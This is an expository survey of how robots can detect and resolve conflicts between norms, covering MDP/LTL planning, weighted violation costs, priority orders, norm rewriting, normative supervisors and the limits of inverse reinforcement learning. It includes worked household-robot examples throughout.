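A robot cannot find every conflict by comparing the behaviours its norms govern. If it must run three unrelated errands but has time for only two, its norms conflict even though the behaviours they require do not overlap. Alcaraz (2026) argues more broadly in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that methods reasoning from explicit norms often struggle in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of actions are unclear.

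Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore use the MDP and the LTL formulas to work out which norms the robot can obey from its current state. They build on a 2011 planning method by Ding and colleagues. The bedroom example, in which a robot must clean up a mess without vacuuming while the resident sleeps, is small enough to work through by hand.

The planner first turns the norms into automata. An automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them according to which statements are true at each time step. The automaton for the noise norm, G(asleep → ¬vacuum), has two states. It starts in *kept* and moves permanently to *broken* if the vacuum runs while the resident is asleep. The automaton for the cleaning norm, G(mess → F ¬mess), is in *waiting* while there is a mess and in *clean* otherwise.

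A norm that begins with "always" has no end, so the planner has to consider infinite sequences. The robot keeps the noise norm if that norm's automaton never enters *broken*, and it keeps the cleaning norm if that norm's automaton visits *clean* infinitely often. These are deterministic Rabin automata, whose success conditions specify which states the automaton may visit only finitely often and which it must visit infinitely often.

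Next, the planner runs the automata alongside the MDP. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the room and q records the states of the automata. For an action a, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is:

T×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if δ(q, L(s′)) = q′, and 0 otherwise

T is the transition function of the original MDP, L(s′) is the set of statements true in s′, and δ gives the automata's next states. The room behaves as before, but the robot can now base its choice on each norm's current status without storing its whole history.

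The planner then looks for sets of states in which the robot can follow all the norms forever. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in each, within which the robot can stay indefinitely and get from any state to any other. An end component is accepting if staying in it and visiting all its states again and again satisfies the conditions for success.

In the bedroom example, the states in which the floor is clean, the resident is awake and the noise norm is unbroken form an accepting end component. If the resident has woken and the robot rests forever beside the mess, the robot is also in an end component, but not an accepting one, because the cleaning automaton stays in its *waiting* state.

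Finally, the planner computes the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. Let p be the robot's chance of success if it rests until the resident wakes and then vacuums. At each step the resident stays asleep with probability 0.9, and the robot's chance of success is still p. With probability 0.1 the resident wakes, and the robot is then certain to succeed. So p = 0.9p + 0.1, which gives p = 1. No policy can do better, so the norms do not conflict. In larger problems, the planner uses a linear program to solve for the probabilities of all the states at once.

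Under the stricter cleaning norm, which requires the robot to clean up at once, the best policy has only a 0.1 probability of keeping all the norms. If the resident has taken a sleeping pill and cannot wake, that probability falls to zero. The planner detects a conflict when even the best policy has no chance of keeping all the norms. Every policy then scores zero, so the robot cannot use the scores to choose between them. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend norms in exchange for a penalty.

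A robot can get a result of zero even when its norms do not conflict with each other. In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulations, a vacuum cleaner has the single norm that all rooms must always be clean. At each step there is a 20% chance that a person makes a new mess, and the robot sometimes has to recharge, so it cannot satisfy even this one norm. A robot should therefore test each norm alone before it tests them in combination. Testing combinations also shows which norms are responsible for a conflict, but ten norms have 1,023 possible combinations.

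The time and memory that Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm needs for even a single test grow exponentially with the number of norms. Their planner also assumes that the robot knows the exact probability of every outcome, which they acknowledge is rarely true. If the robot's model sets the probability of the resident waking to zero when there is really a small chance, the planner will report a conflict that does not exist.

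### Should a one-in-a-hundred chance count as a conflict?

Suppose the resident under the stricter cleaning norm has a 1% chance of waking at each step. The highest probability of keeping both norms is then 0.01, so they do not conflict by the zero test. This agrees with Goble's formula, in which obligations conflict only if they cannot be met together, since an outcome with a probability of 0.01 is still possible. Any other cut-off, such as 0.05, would need its own justification.

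The zero test would still serve the household badly. A planner that maximises the chance of keeping every norm would have the robot vacuum beside the sleeping resident, because vacuuming has a one in a hundred chance of success and resting has none. In the other 99 cases, the robot would break the noise norm. The planner would choose vacuuming even if the household cared far more about sleep than about the mess, because it does not account for how much each norm matters.

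The test can also find a conflict where there is hardly any problem. A robot might have a 99% chance of keeping all its norms on any given day, regardless of what happened on other days. Its chance of going a year without a lapse would be about 2.6%, and its chance of keeping the norms forever would be zero.

A more useful test would be to compare the robot's chance of keeping the norms together with its chance of keeping each one alone, over a fixed period such as a day. In the bedroom, the robot can be certain of keeping either norm on its own, but has only a 1% chance of keeping both. The robot should treat this as a conflict because the large drop shows that the norms interfere with each other. A clumsy robot with a 1% chance of following a single norm needs better skills or a different task, not a way of choosing between norms.

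### When there may be a way out

Even a correct calculation covers only the actions in the robot's model. The care robot's model might include the wireless connection but not the landline in the kitchen. The planner would then find no way to get permission to relieve the patient's pain, although the robot could phone the supervisor.

In *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018) use the term "moral quasi-dilemma" for a situation in which every course of action the robot knows of violates some moral requirement, but the robot cannot be sure that no better one exists. The robot can settle the question only by finding a better course of action or by ruling out every possible plan, and ruling out every plan is usually infeasible.

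One of their examples changes the trolley problem. A person in the cab of a train with failed brakes has ten seconds to decide whether to divert it from five workers towards one. The person doesn't know what the cab's many buttons and levers do, and one of them might stop the train. In another example, a military drone can kill a terrorist before he murders twelve people, but its weapon would also kill four civilians nearby. A system that considers only firing or not firing would miss the possibility of first drawing him away from the civilians.

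A robot can miss a solution because it has too many possible plans to consider. It can then search by thinking, which takes time but changes little else around it. It can also miss a solution because it lacks information, and then it may have to act to learn more, for example by trying a lever.

Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a robot should search for another option before it accepts that it has to violate a requirement. If it treats a solvable case as a true dilemma, it will commit a violation it could have avoided. If it searches, it may find an option that violates nothing, or at least does less wrong than the options it started with. Designers who want robots to violate moral requirements as little as possible should therefore make them search when there is enough time.

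Time pressure limits this argument. The robot needs to remember the best plan it has found and stop searching while it can still carry that plan out. If diverting the train takes two seconds, the robot can spend at most eight seconds looking for a way to save everyone. If it searches for longer, it might be too late to save anyone.

Searching can also cause harm before the deadline. For example, the care robot's patient stays in pain while the robot looks for another phone. More searching is worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the chance of success, is greater than the harm of waiting. The robot will often have to guess that chance.

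Physical exploration is riskier, because pulling an unfamiliar lever could make things worse or destroy the solution the robot was looking for. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that the robot may then do best to treat the case as an ordinary dilemma, except when it can try actions that are very unlikely to do harm, such as shouting and waving at the workers on the track. The robot also needs good rules of thumb for choosing which plans to examine, and it may not solve every solvable case in time.

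Observers may misjudge a robot that is searching for a third option, because planning can look like doing nothing. Participants in the mine experiments blamed robots for doing nothing, but they did not judge an agent that was still searching. Kasenberg and colleagues call for research on how people assign blame in such cases. The care robot could at least tell the patient that it is still trying to reach the supervisor and how long it will keep trying.

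## How can a robot choose what to give up?

A robot that cannot find a way to keep all its norms must break at least one. It can do so briefly or permanently, now or later, and with certainty or only with some probability. Kasenberg and Scheutz designed their norm conflict resolution algorithm (NCR) to compare all these possibilities on one scale. NCR calculates a violation cost for each course of action and finds the policy with the lowest expected cost.

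### Suspending a norm

NCR stores each norm as an LTL formula with a positive weight. At every time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action, such as vacuuming, and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton moves to its next state. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though that time step had not happened, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. It can resume the norm at the next step.

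The robot gives later violations less weight by multiplying the penalty for a violation at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Kasenberg and Scheutz use γ = 0.99, so a violation 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same violation now.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, define the violation cost of a trajectory τ for a single norm φ as follows:

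Viol(τ, φ) = min over J of Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t in J

J can be any set of time steps such that φ becomes true of the trajectory once those steps are left out. The cost for a whole set of norms is the weighted sum:

Viol(τ) = w₁ Viol(τ, φ₁) + w₂ Viol(τ, φ₂) + … + wₙ Viol(τ, φₙ)

For example, the strict cleaning norm from the bedroom, G(mess → X ¬mess), requires any mess to be gone at the next step. Suppose there is a mess at steps 0 to 3 and the floor is clean from step 4 on. Removing steps 1, 2 and 3 satisfies the norm, because the clean floor then comes right after the mess at step 0. The weights of the removed steps add up to γ + γ² + γ³, or about 2.94. Removing steps 0, 1 and 2 would also satisfy the norm, but earlier steps have larger weights, so the total would be about 2.97. The violation cost is the smaller of these totals, 2.94.

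### Finding the cheapest policy

The robot cannot know in advance which trajectory it will follow, so it minimises the expected cost. Its planner builds a product MDP, as it does when detecting conflicts, but adds the keep-or-suspend choices to the actions. It then uses value iteration, a method that starts with a rough estimate of the cost from each state and repeatedly improves it. For a product state x in which the room is in state s, each round computes:

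V(x) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × min over suspensions of [weights of the suspended norms + γ V(x′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and x′ is the resulting product state. The inner minimum comes after the transition, so the robot observes the outcome before deciding which norms to suspend for that step.

Suppose that in the bedroom example, the strict cleaning norm has a weight of 1 and the noise norm has a weight of 20. If the robot vacuums immediately, there is a 0.9 chance that the resident is still asleep and the robot must suspend the noise norm for a step, so the expected penalty is 0.9 × 20 = 18.

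If the robot waits, it incurs a penalty of 1, because the mess is still there at the next step. It then faces the same choice again with probability 0.9; otherwise the resident has woken, and the robot can vacuum with no further penalty. The total penalty W for waiting satisfies W = 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × W. Starting from an estimate of 0, value iteration gives 1, then 1.89, then 2.68, and settles at about 9.17. The robot waits because this is lower than the penalty for vacuuming now.

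If the noise norm had a weight of 5, the penalty for vacuuming would be only 4.5 and the robot would vacuum at once. The break-even weight is about 10.2.

A robot can have a low violation cost without following its norms. The more relaxed norm G(mess → F ¬mess) requires a mess to be gone eventually, so no single time step breaks it. A robot could therefore put off cleaning forever without suspending the norm. To prevent this, the planner considers only policies that lead to an accepting end component, a set of states in which the robot can satisfy the unsuspended norms forever. It assigns the maximum possible cost to states from which the robot cannot reach such a component.

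Even inside an accepting end component, the actions with the lowest penalty might never take the robot through a state that it must keep visiting, such as one with a clean floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz's basic remedy is to have the robot occasionally take a random action that keeps it inside the component. In practice, they got better results by removing all but the lowest-penalty actions and searching for accepting end components again, which solved the problem in every domain they tested.

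The planner often finds several actions that satisfy the norms equally well. Another algorithm can then choose among them to pursue the robot's ordinary goals, so the norms still take precedence.

### Changing past decisions

The planner does this once, before the robot acts. At each later step, the robot reconsiders which norms it should have suspended. It lists every product state x that fits its history, along with C(x), the lowest total penalty for past suspensions that would have led to x. It then takes its current state to be the x that minimises C(x) + γᵗ⁺¹ V(x), the penalty so far plus the expected penalty to come.

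Suppose a robot has the norm that whenever it promises someone a glass of water, it brings one at the next step. It makes a promise at step 4, then drops the only glass. If it kept the norm in force at step 4, the norm's automaton would still require a delivery that can never happen, so the robot would have to suspend the norm at every later step, for a total penalty of about 95 times the norm's weight. If it instead suspended the norm retroactively at step 4, the penalty would be only 0.96 times the weight.

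This keeps one piece of bad luck from dominating all the robot's later decisions, but it also makes promises too easy to abandon. If the robot had a second glass, the penalty for bringing the water one step late would be 0.95 times the weight, slightly less than the penalty for dropping the promise. The penalty for bringing it two steps late would be 1.89 times the weight, so the robot would drop the promise, even though a thirsty person would probably still want the water.

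### The vacuum cleaner's choices

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested NCR on the simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms, weighted 1 for the cleaning duty, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for the robot's own safety and 40,000 for human safety. The robot starts in one of two rooms and a human in the other. The human has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step. In the first three scenarios, the human also makes new messes.

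In the first scenario, described earlier, the robot has only the cleaning duty and cannot always satisfy it. NCR still gives it a sensible policy, which is to vacuum for as long as it can and then recharge. Neglecting the cleaning briefly is better than letting the battery die, which would stop the robot from ever cleaning again.

The other three scenarios involve conflicts between norms:

| Scenario | Option | What the robot gives up | Violation cost |
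|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that could damage the robot but will dry in three steps | Wait | Cleaning, for three steps | 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 |
| | Vacuum | Its own safety | 200 |
| Broken glass that could injure the human and damage the robot | Leave it for even one step | Cleaning, and perhaps human safety | 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| | Vacuum | Its own safety | 200 |
| The same glass, when the robot can warn the human, who is on the phone | Warn, then leave the glass | Cleaning forever, and perhaps not interrupting | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
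| | Vacuum | Its own safety | 200 |

The robot waits for the puddle to dry and meanwhile cleans any new mess in the other room. It vacuums the glass when it cannot warn anyone. Leaving the glass forever would incur a penalty of about 260,000, because the human would keep walking into the room.

In the last scenario, the robot takes one step to reach the human, who has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone. It interrupts the call if necessary and then never cleans up the glass. Once the human knows about the glass, the only remaining reason to vacuum it is the cleaning duty. The penalty for neglecting that duty forever is 100, half the penalty for damaging the robot once.

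### Discounting and duration

Whether the robot should leave the glass depends on the discount factor, γ. Warning the human and leaving the glass carries a penalty of 4γ + 1/(1 − γ), while vacuuming carries a penalty of 200 whatever γ is. The two penalties are equal when γ is about 0.9949. Above that value, the robot should vacuum the glass and accept the damage. When γ is 0.999, for example, the penalty for leaving the glass is about 1,004.

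The norms, their weights and the danger from the glass are all unchanged. Kasenberg and Scheutz include the discount factor to keep costs finite. Without it, breaking any norm forever would have an infinite cost, and the robot could not compare two policies that both did so. But the discount factor also determines whether the robot should sacrifice itself to clean the floor.

The length of a time step matters in a similar way, because shortening it can reverse the robot's decision. Suppose a designer halves the time step and changes γ to about 0.995, so that discounting per minute stays the same. A permanent mess now lasts for twice as many steps and costs about 199.5, while damage to the robot still counts as one step and costs 200. Adding the expected cost of the interruption brings the total for leaving the glass to about 203.5. This is more than the cost of the damage, so the robot now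 vacuums.

Discounting is hardest to defend when the violation is serious. With γ at 0.99, an injury to a human that is certain to happen in 528 steps, or just under nine minutes if a step lasts one second, has a discounted penalty of about 198. This is less than the penalty for damage to the robot now, so the robot would let the injury happen if it could prevent it only by damaging itself immediately.

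Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is "debatable" whether discounting future wrongs is valid, and they mention two alternatives. The first is to count violations only up to a fixed time limit, which they say would be similarly short-sighted. In the last scenario, the robot would leave the glass if the limit were 150 steps and vacuum it if the limit were 250.

The second alternative is to minimise the average cost per step over an infinite time. Leaving the glass would then have an average cost of 1 and vacuuming it an average cost of 0, because a single moment of damage does not affect an average over infinite time. A single injury to a human would not affect it either, so the robot would have no reason to vacuum the glass before someone stepped on it.

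NCR also assumes that how bad a violation is depends mainly on how long it lasts. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that this is probably false for real moral norms. Telling Aria about the surprise slideshow, for example, would take only a moment, but the robot could not undo it. Kasenberg and Scheutz believe their approach could use other measures.

A designer can partly correct for this when deciding which statements are true in each state. The simulated vacuum cleaner can never repair damage, yet its violation cost counts the damage as lasting one step. If the statement "the robot is damaged" stayed true from then on, vacuuming the glass would have a violation cost of 200/(1 − γ), or 20,000 when γ is 0.99. Leaving the glass after a warning would then have a lower violation cost for every value of γ and any length of time step. The decision reverses in the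 original version only because the violation cost counts the permanent damage, unlike the permanent mess, for a single step.

This correction doesn't help with differences in severity. A scratch and a deep cut both count as injuries, but the deep cut is worse for more reasons than its longer healing time. Designers could write separate norms for minor and serious injuries, but each extra norm makes planning harder.

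### Other limits

The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of norms, and suspensions add to that growth. Each norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations, so with four norms the robot has 16 combinations for every ordinary action, and with twenty it has more than a million. The automata also multiply the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using rules of thumb to pick out the norms likely to matter in a given situation.

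NCR also relies on known probabilities, but some decisions stay the same even when those probabilities are far off. In the scenario without a warning, if the human has at least a 0.5% chance of walking in, leaving the glass for a single step is worse than vacuuming it. The robot's estimate of 12.5% could be 25 times too high without changing the result.

A designer must also set the weights by hand, and here the margin can be much smaller. If cleaning had a weight of 2 instead of 1, warning the human and leaving the glass would carry a penalty of 203.96, and the robot would vacuum. Few people could say with confidence whether a robot's safety matters 100 or 200 times as much as a step of cleaning, which is one reason to learn the weights from behaviour.

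Three other approaches do not require these numbers. A strict priority order ranks the norms and never trades a higher one for a lower one. Rewriting adds exceptions to the norms until they no longer overlap. A supervising module checks the actions of a robot that has learned its task separately and blocks those that break a norm. The table shows what each approach would do in the vacuum cleaner's three conflicts. The entries for these three come from applying their rules by hand, not from simulations.

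| Scenario | Weights, γ = 0.99 | Strict priority | Rewritten norms | Supervisor that counts norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait | Wait | Wait | Tie |
| Glass, no warning possible | Vacuum | Vacuum | Vacuum | Vacuum |
| Glass, warning possible | Warn and leave it | Warn and leave it, if the warning removes all risk | Vacuum | Vacuum |

### Strict priority orders

Suppose the robot ranks human safety first, then its own safety, then not interrupting, then cleaning. It first finds the policies with the fewest expected injuries to people. Among those, it keeps the ones with the least expected damage to itself, and so on down the list. This is a lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

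With this ranking, the robot leaves the glass after a warning, whatever the discount factor, because no amount of mess can outweigh damage to the robot. The designer also does not have to specify how much more one norm matters than another.

A strict order of norms has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. If the human still had a one-in-a-million chance of stepping on the glass after being warned, the robot would have to vacuum it and damage itself. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, the robot would still choose the warning as long as the remaining chance of injury was below about 0.24%. Almost any action changes the risk to people slightly, so a robot with a strict order might rarely consider its lower norms.

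The same thing happens between the lower norms. Suppose a puddle takes twenty steps to dry, while vacuuming it takes three and has a 1% chance of damaging the robot. Waiting would have a violation cost of about 18 and vacuuming about 5, so a robot that uses weights would vacuum, while one that ranks its own safety above cleaning would wait.

Much recent work on priority orders uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example of ranked objectives. It argues that there is generally no straightforward way to turn such a ranking into a single reward without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a less important objective first. Its algorithms instead learn from a separate reward for each objective.

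Some methods use thresholds to make the order less strict. In the version that Alcaraz describes, the agent considers its objectives from most to least important. For each one, it keeps only the actions that score above a threshold, or the best available action if none do. If the threshold allowed a 0.1% chance of injury, the vacuum cleaner could warn the human and leave the glass despite a tiny remaining risk. But the designer must then choose numbers by hand again.

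These methods can also be unreliable. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the few earlier approaches were rules of thumb without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation, the recursion that value iteration relies on, does not apply to them. Some can fail to reach the agent's goal. However, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that its own algorithms converge.

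Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, take a ranking from the designer and work out the weights that enforce it. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, and a restraining bolt is a device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. For each norm, a temporal-logic formula defines a violation, and the agent is punished whenever the formula becomes true.

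The method first computes the policies that are best under some choice of weights. From these, it picks the one with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then of the second norm, and so on. Later violations are again discounted. A linear program then finds the smallest weights that make this policy better than all the others. If norms conflict, no policy can minimise violations of every norm at once, but Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy respecting the ranking always exists.

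The test case is a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The more important of its two norms is to reach the market before sunset, and the other is to stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. With only the norm about danger, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. With both norms, it crosses one dangerous area to reach the market and avoids a second, even though the route through the second offers more resources.

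The more important norm, reaching the market, received a smaller computed weight (15.5) than avoiding danger (57.5), probably because the merchant already earns rewards at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there. These weights therefore measure how much incentive the merchant needs to follow the ranking on this map, while Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights are meant to express how much each norm matters. If someone moved the market, the merchant might need new weights for the same ranking.

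The calculation is also slow. Computing the weights for these two norms took about two and a half hours on one processor core, which Neufeld and colleagues describe as a lot of computation.

A robot could combine ranking and weighting. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest grouping norms into ranked classes and using weights only within a class, though their simulations used weights alone. A household might rank human safety above everything else and let the robot weigh cleaning against avoiding interruptions. The robot would still have to let any risk to a person, however small, override its other norms.

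### Rewriting the norms

*Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) removes a conflict by changing one of the norms. Each norm applies to particular agents, actions, times and ranges of values. For example, one norm requires an agent to deploy a sensor where x is from 10 to 50 and y is from 5 to 45, but another forbids deploying it where x is from 5 to 60 and y is from 15 to 40.

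The two areas overlap where x is from 10 to 50 and y is from 15 to 40. The method cuts this overlap out of the prohibition, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call curtailing a norm. This leaves two smaller prohibitions, one for x from 5 up to 10 and one for x above 50 and up to 60, and the obligation stays as it was.

A separate policy determines which norm to curtail. It can follow legal principles such as *lex posterior* (the newer norm prevails) or *lex superior* (the norm from the higher authority prevails). The system also records the order in which it adopted its norms. If someone later withdraws a norm, the system can undo the changes that norm caused. A household robot could use this when a guest leaves and the guest's instructions no longer apply.

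A designer could apply the same idea to the vacuum cleaner by adding two exceptions. The cleaning duty would not cover messes that could damage the robot, and the rule against damage would not cover messes that could injure people. The robot would then wait for the puddle to dry and vacuum the glass, as it does when the norms are weighted.

The results differ once the robot can warn the human. Vacuuming the glass breaks none of the rewritten norms, because the rule against damage no longer covers it. Warning the human might interrupt a phone call, which is still forbidden. The robot therefore vacuums and damages itself, although a short interruption would have kept the human safe. The exception was reasonable when vacuuming was the only way to protect people, but it applies even when the robot has other options. The designer would need another exception for cases where the robot can warn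 the human.

The legal principles can go wrong for a similar reason, since they rank norms by date or author rather than by what is at stake. If the resident's most recent instruction was never to interrupt a phone call, *lex posterior* would have the robot keep quiet about the glass. If the robot used weights instead, the age of the instruction would make no difference.

*Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) objects that methods of this kind generally assume that the outcomes of actions are certain. In the vacuum cleaner example, the human has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step, so with such a method the designer has to decide how likely an injury must be to trigger the exception for dangerous messes. NCR does not need a cut-off, because it multiplies the probability by the weight.

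Rewriting can also produce a great many norms. If a new norm conflicts with ten old ones, each with three conditions, curtailing the new norm could in the worst case produce 59,049 versions of it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. An advantage of rewriting, when there are a few stable norms with clear boundaries, is that people can read the result and correct it before the robot acts.

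### Supervising a learner

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add norms to an agent that has already learned its task. At each step, a separate module receives the current state and the available actions. A theorem prover works out which actions would break a norm and removes them. The agent then picks the action it has learned to prefer from those that remain. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor allows only the "lesser evil", the action or actions with the highest score:

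score = number of norms applied − number of norms defeated

The supervisor scores each action by treating it as obligatory, counting the norms that support this, and subtracting the number of norms that forbid the action. The score does not reflect how important the norms are, but the logic lets a designer rank one rule above another, which can resolve a conflict before the score is needed.

The vacuum cleaner's results depend on how a designer translates its norms into rules about single actions. In one version, the cleaning and human-safety norms each require vacuuming when they apply, the robot-safety norm forbids it, and the rules are unranked. For the puddle, one norm supports vacuuming and one forbids it, so vacuuming scores 0. Waiting also scores 0, because no rule mentions it. The supervisor therefore allows both actions, and a robot that had learned to value clean floors might vacuum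 the puddle and damage itself. If the norms are weighted instead, waiting wins by 200 to about 3.

For the broken glass, two norms support vacuuming and one forbids it, so vacuuming scores 1 and the supervisor chooses it. Weights give the same result, but without them the supervisor would choose vacuuming even if human safety mattered very little. When the robot can warn the human, human safety supports the warning and the norm about interruptions forbids it, so the warning scores 0 and the supervisor again chooses vacuuming.

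The supervisor has worked well when there is a clear prohibition and usually a permitted alternative. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested it on Pac-Man, in which the player can earn points by eating ghosts while they are scared. They took an agent that had learned to eat ghosts and forbade it to do so. Over 1,000 games, the average number of ghosts it ate per game fell from about 1.7 to 0.04. It still won about 91% of its games, although its average score dropped because it no longer earned points for ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues could add or change norms without retraining the agent.

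The remaining violations show a weakness of checking one action at a time. Pac-Man was sometimes trapped between two scared ghosts, where every move risked eating one. Each earlier move had been permitted, so the supervisor did not stop Pac-Man from entering the trap. NCR plans ahead, so it would account for the risk of a violation before Pac-Man entered the trap, provided that its model included the ghosts' movements.

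In the 2021 paper, Neufeld and colleagues used the supervisor's records of violations to find four dangerous places in the maze and added a norm against entering them. In a version of the game where only the blue ghost was off-limits, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from about one in 100 games to none. The difference is too small to show how well the extra norm works. A household robot would also have to break its existing norms a few times before anyone could add one like this.

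Another option is to use the supervisor during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) has it punish the agent for violations, and reports that this works whatever the size of the punishment. An agent trained this way can learn to avoid actions that lead to violations later, but it needs retraining whenever its norms change. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) notes that the existing techniques can handle only some systems of norms, and adds a method called violation counting to supplement them.

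Alcaraz goes further and has the agent, rather than the supervisor, learn how to act when norms conflict. The supervisor looks at the state the agent has reached and judges whether the agent broke a norm without a valid exception. Alcaraz argues that a supervisor cannot realistically work out beforehand which actions are legitimate when their outcomes are uncertain and the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

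## Why learn explicit norms instead of a reward function?

The planners, priority orders and supervisors described above all need someone to supply the norms. A robot could instead learn from how people behave. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which takes a set of observed trajectories and an MDP without rewards, and searches for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be near-optimal. The robot can then try to maximise that reward without representing any norms.

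### One reward for two norms

Suppose a robot watches someone who follows the two conflicting norms from the bedroom example: clean up messes at once, and don't make noise while someone is asleep. This person considers the second norm more important, so when there is a mess beside a sleeping resident, they wait until the resident wakes to vacuum it.

At least two reward functions explain this behaviour. One gives a penalty of 1 for each step with a mess and 20 for vacuuming beside the resident while they are asleep. The other gives a reward of 1 for resting while the resident is asleep and 1 for vacuuming a mess while they are awake. Both fit the observations equally well, but only the first penalises a mess while the resident sleeps.

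The difference matters if the household buys a silent sweeper. A robot with the two norms would sweep at once, because sweeping would now satisfy both. A robot with the second reward function would keep resting beside the mess, because it has learned the person's compromise but not the norms behind it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem for someone who pursues a task under a constraint. IRL recovers a single merged reward:

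r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ\* c(s, a)

Here r is the reward for the task, c is the cost of violating the constraint and λ\* is the weight on that cost. The robot needs λ\* to separate c from the rest, and finding λ\* is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

### Norms about the past

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) respond to a proposal to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to give AI systems human values. They argue that a reward based only on the current state cannot express norms that depend on what happened earlier, that people cannot easily inspect or correct what the system has learned, and that it generalises poorly to unfamiliar situations.

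The norm "pay before leaving" depends on history, which the current state may not record. Suppose each state records where a shopper is, whether they are holding a trinket and whether they are paying at that moment. One shopper picks up the trinket, pays and walks to the door. Another picks it up and walks straight to the door. Both are now in the same state, but only the shopper who paid is allowed to leave.

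A standard reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so both shoppers get the same reward for leaving. For any such reward, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. A robot following that policy would either leave with the trinket whether or not it had paid, or never leave with it. A reward could make leaving and staying equally good, but it would then not guide the robot's choice between them.

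In LTL, the norm is (¬leave U pay) ∨ G ¬leave, where *leave* means leaving with the trinket. Its automaton moves from *unpaid* to *paid* when the shopper pays, which gives the robot the memory it needs.

Arnold and colleagues prove their point with an abstract example that works like a hall between a kitchen and a bedroom. A robot that enters the hall from the kitchen must go on to the bedroom, and one that enters from the bedroom must not go back there. The right turn depends on where the robot came from, which the current state does not include. A policy without memory will therefore break the norms at least half the time. Arnold and colleagues say that any such policy will break them exactly half the time, but that is the rate for a robot that chooses at random on each visit to the hall. A robot that always turns the same way breaks a norm on every visit, except perhaps the first.

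### The consent experiment

In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) tested IRL on a simulated care robot. The robot should give care only while the person wants it. At each step, the person has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. Otherwise they say nothing and their last signal still applies. The state records the current signal (consent, withdrawal or none) and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so there are six possible states.

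In each of 500 trials, a planner that knew the norm demonstrated the right behaviour in 30 trajectories of 30 steps. IRL then inferred a reward function from these trajectories. A robot using that reward function did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps in every trial, roughly what random choice would produce. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to the robot's inability to remember the last signal.

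The experiment does not show this, because the robot can use its previous action as a memory. It can obey a signal when there is one and otherwise repeat its last action. This policy depends only on the current state and never breaks the norm. A reward of 1 for each action that fits the policy and 0 for any other would be enough to teach it.

IRL probably failed for a narrower reason. The algorithm used six features, one for each state, so the reward could not depend on which action the robot took in a state. The robot's action also doesn't affect the person's signals, only whether the next state records care. The same action is therefore best in every state, and a robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time. Removing the robot's previous action from the state would make the experiment a real test of memory.

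Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference, their method for learning LTL formulas from behaviour, on this problem. They say that it could find the consent norm in principle, but that the norm's complexity would make the search slow. They ran it instead on a four-by-four grid in which each cell had a random reward and the observed agent simply maximised its reward, so the two methods were never tested on the same task. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the inferred norms earned nearly as much reward as the agent.

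They compare this result to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. This can be useful even when it has neither. But the agent in the grid had no norms, so the robot inferred norms that did not exist. A household robot that has to detect norm conflicts might likewise mistake a resident's habit for a norm, then report conflicts that nobody else recognises.

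### Inspecting and transferring what a robot has learned

Arnold and colleagues also describe a shop where an agent can buy or steal a trinket. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent and costs $30, and the penalty for getting caught stealing is 100. Buying it leaves the agent $30 better off, so stealing has a higher expected value if the chance of getting caught is below about 30%. A robot that used IRL to learn from such an agent would learn to shoplift.

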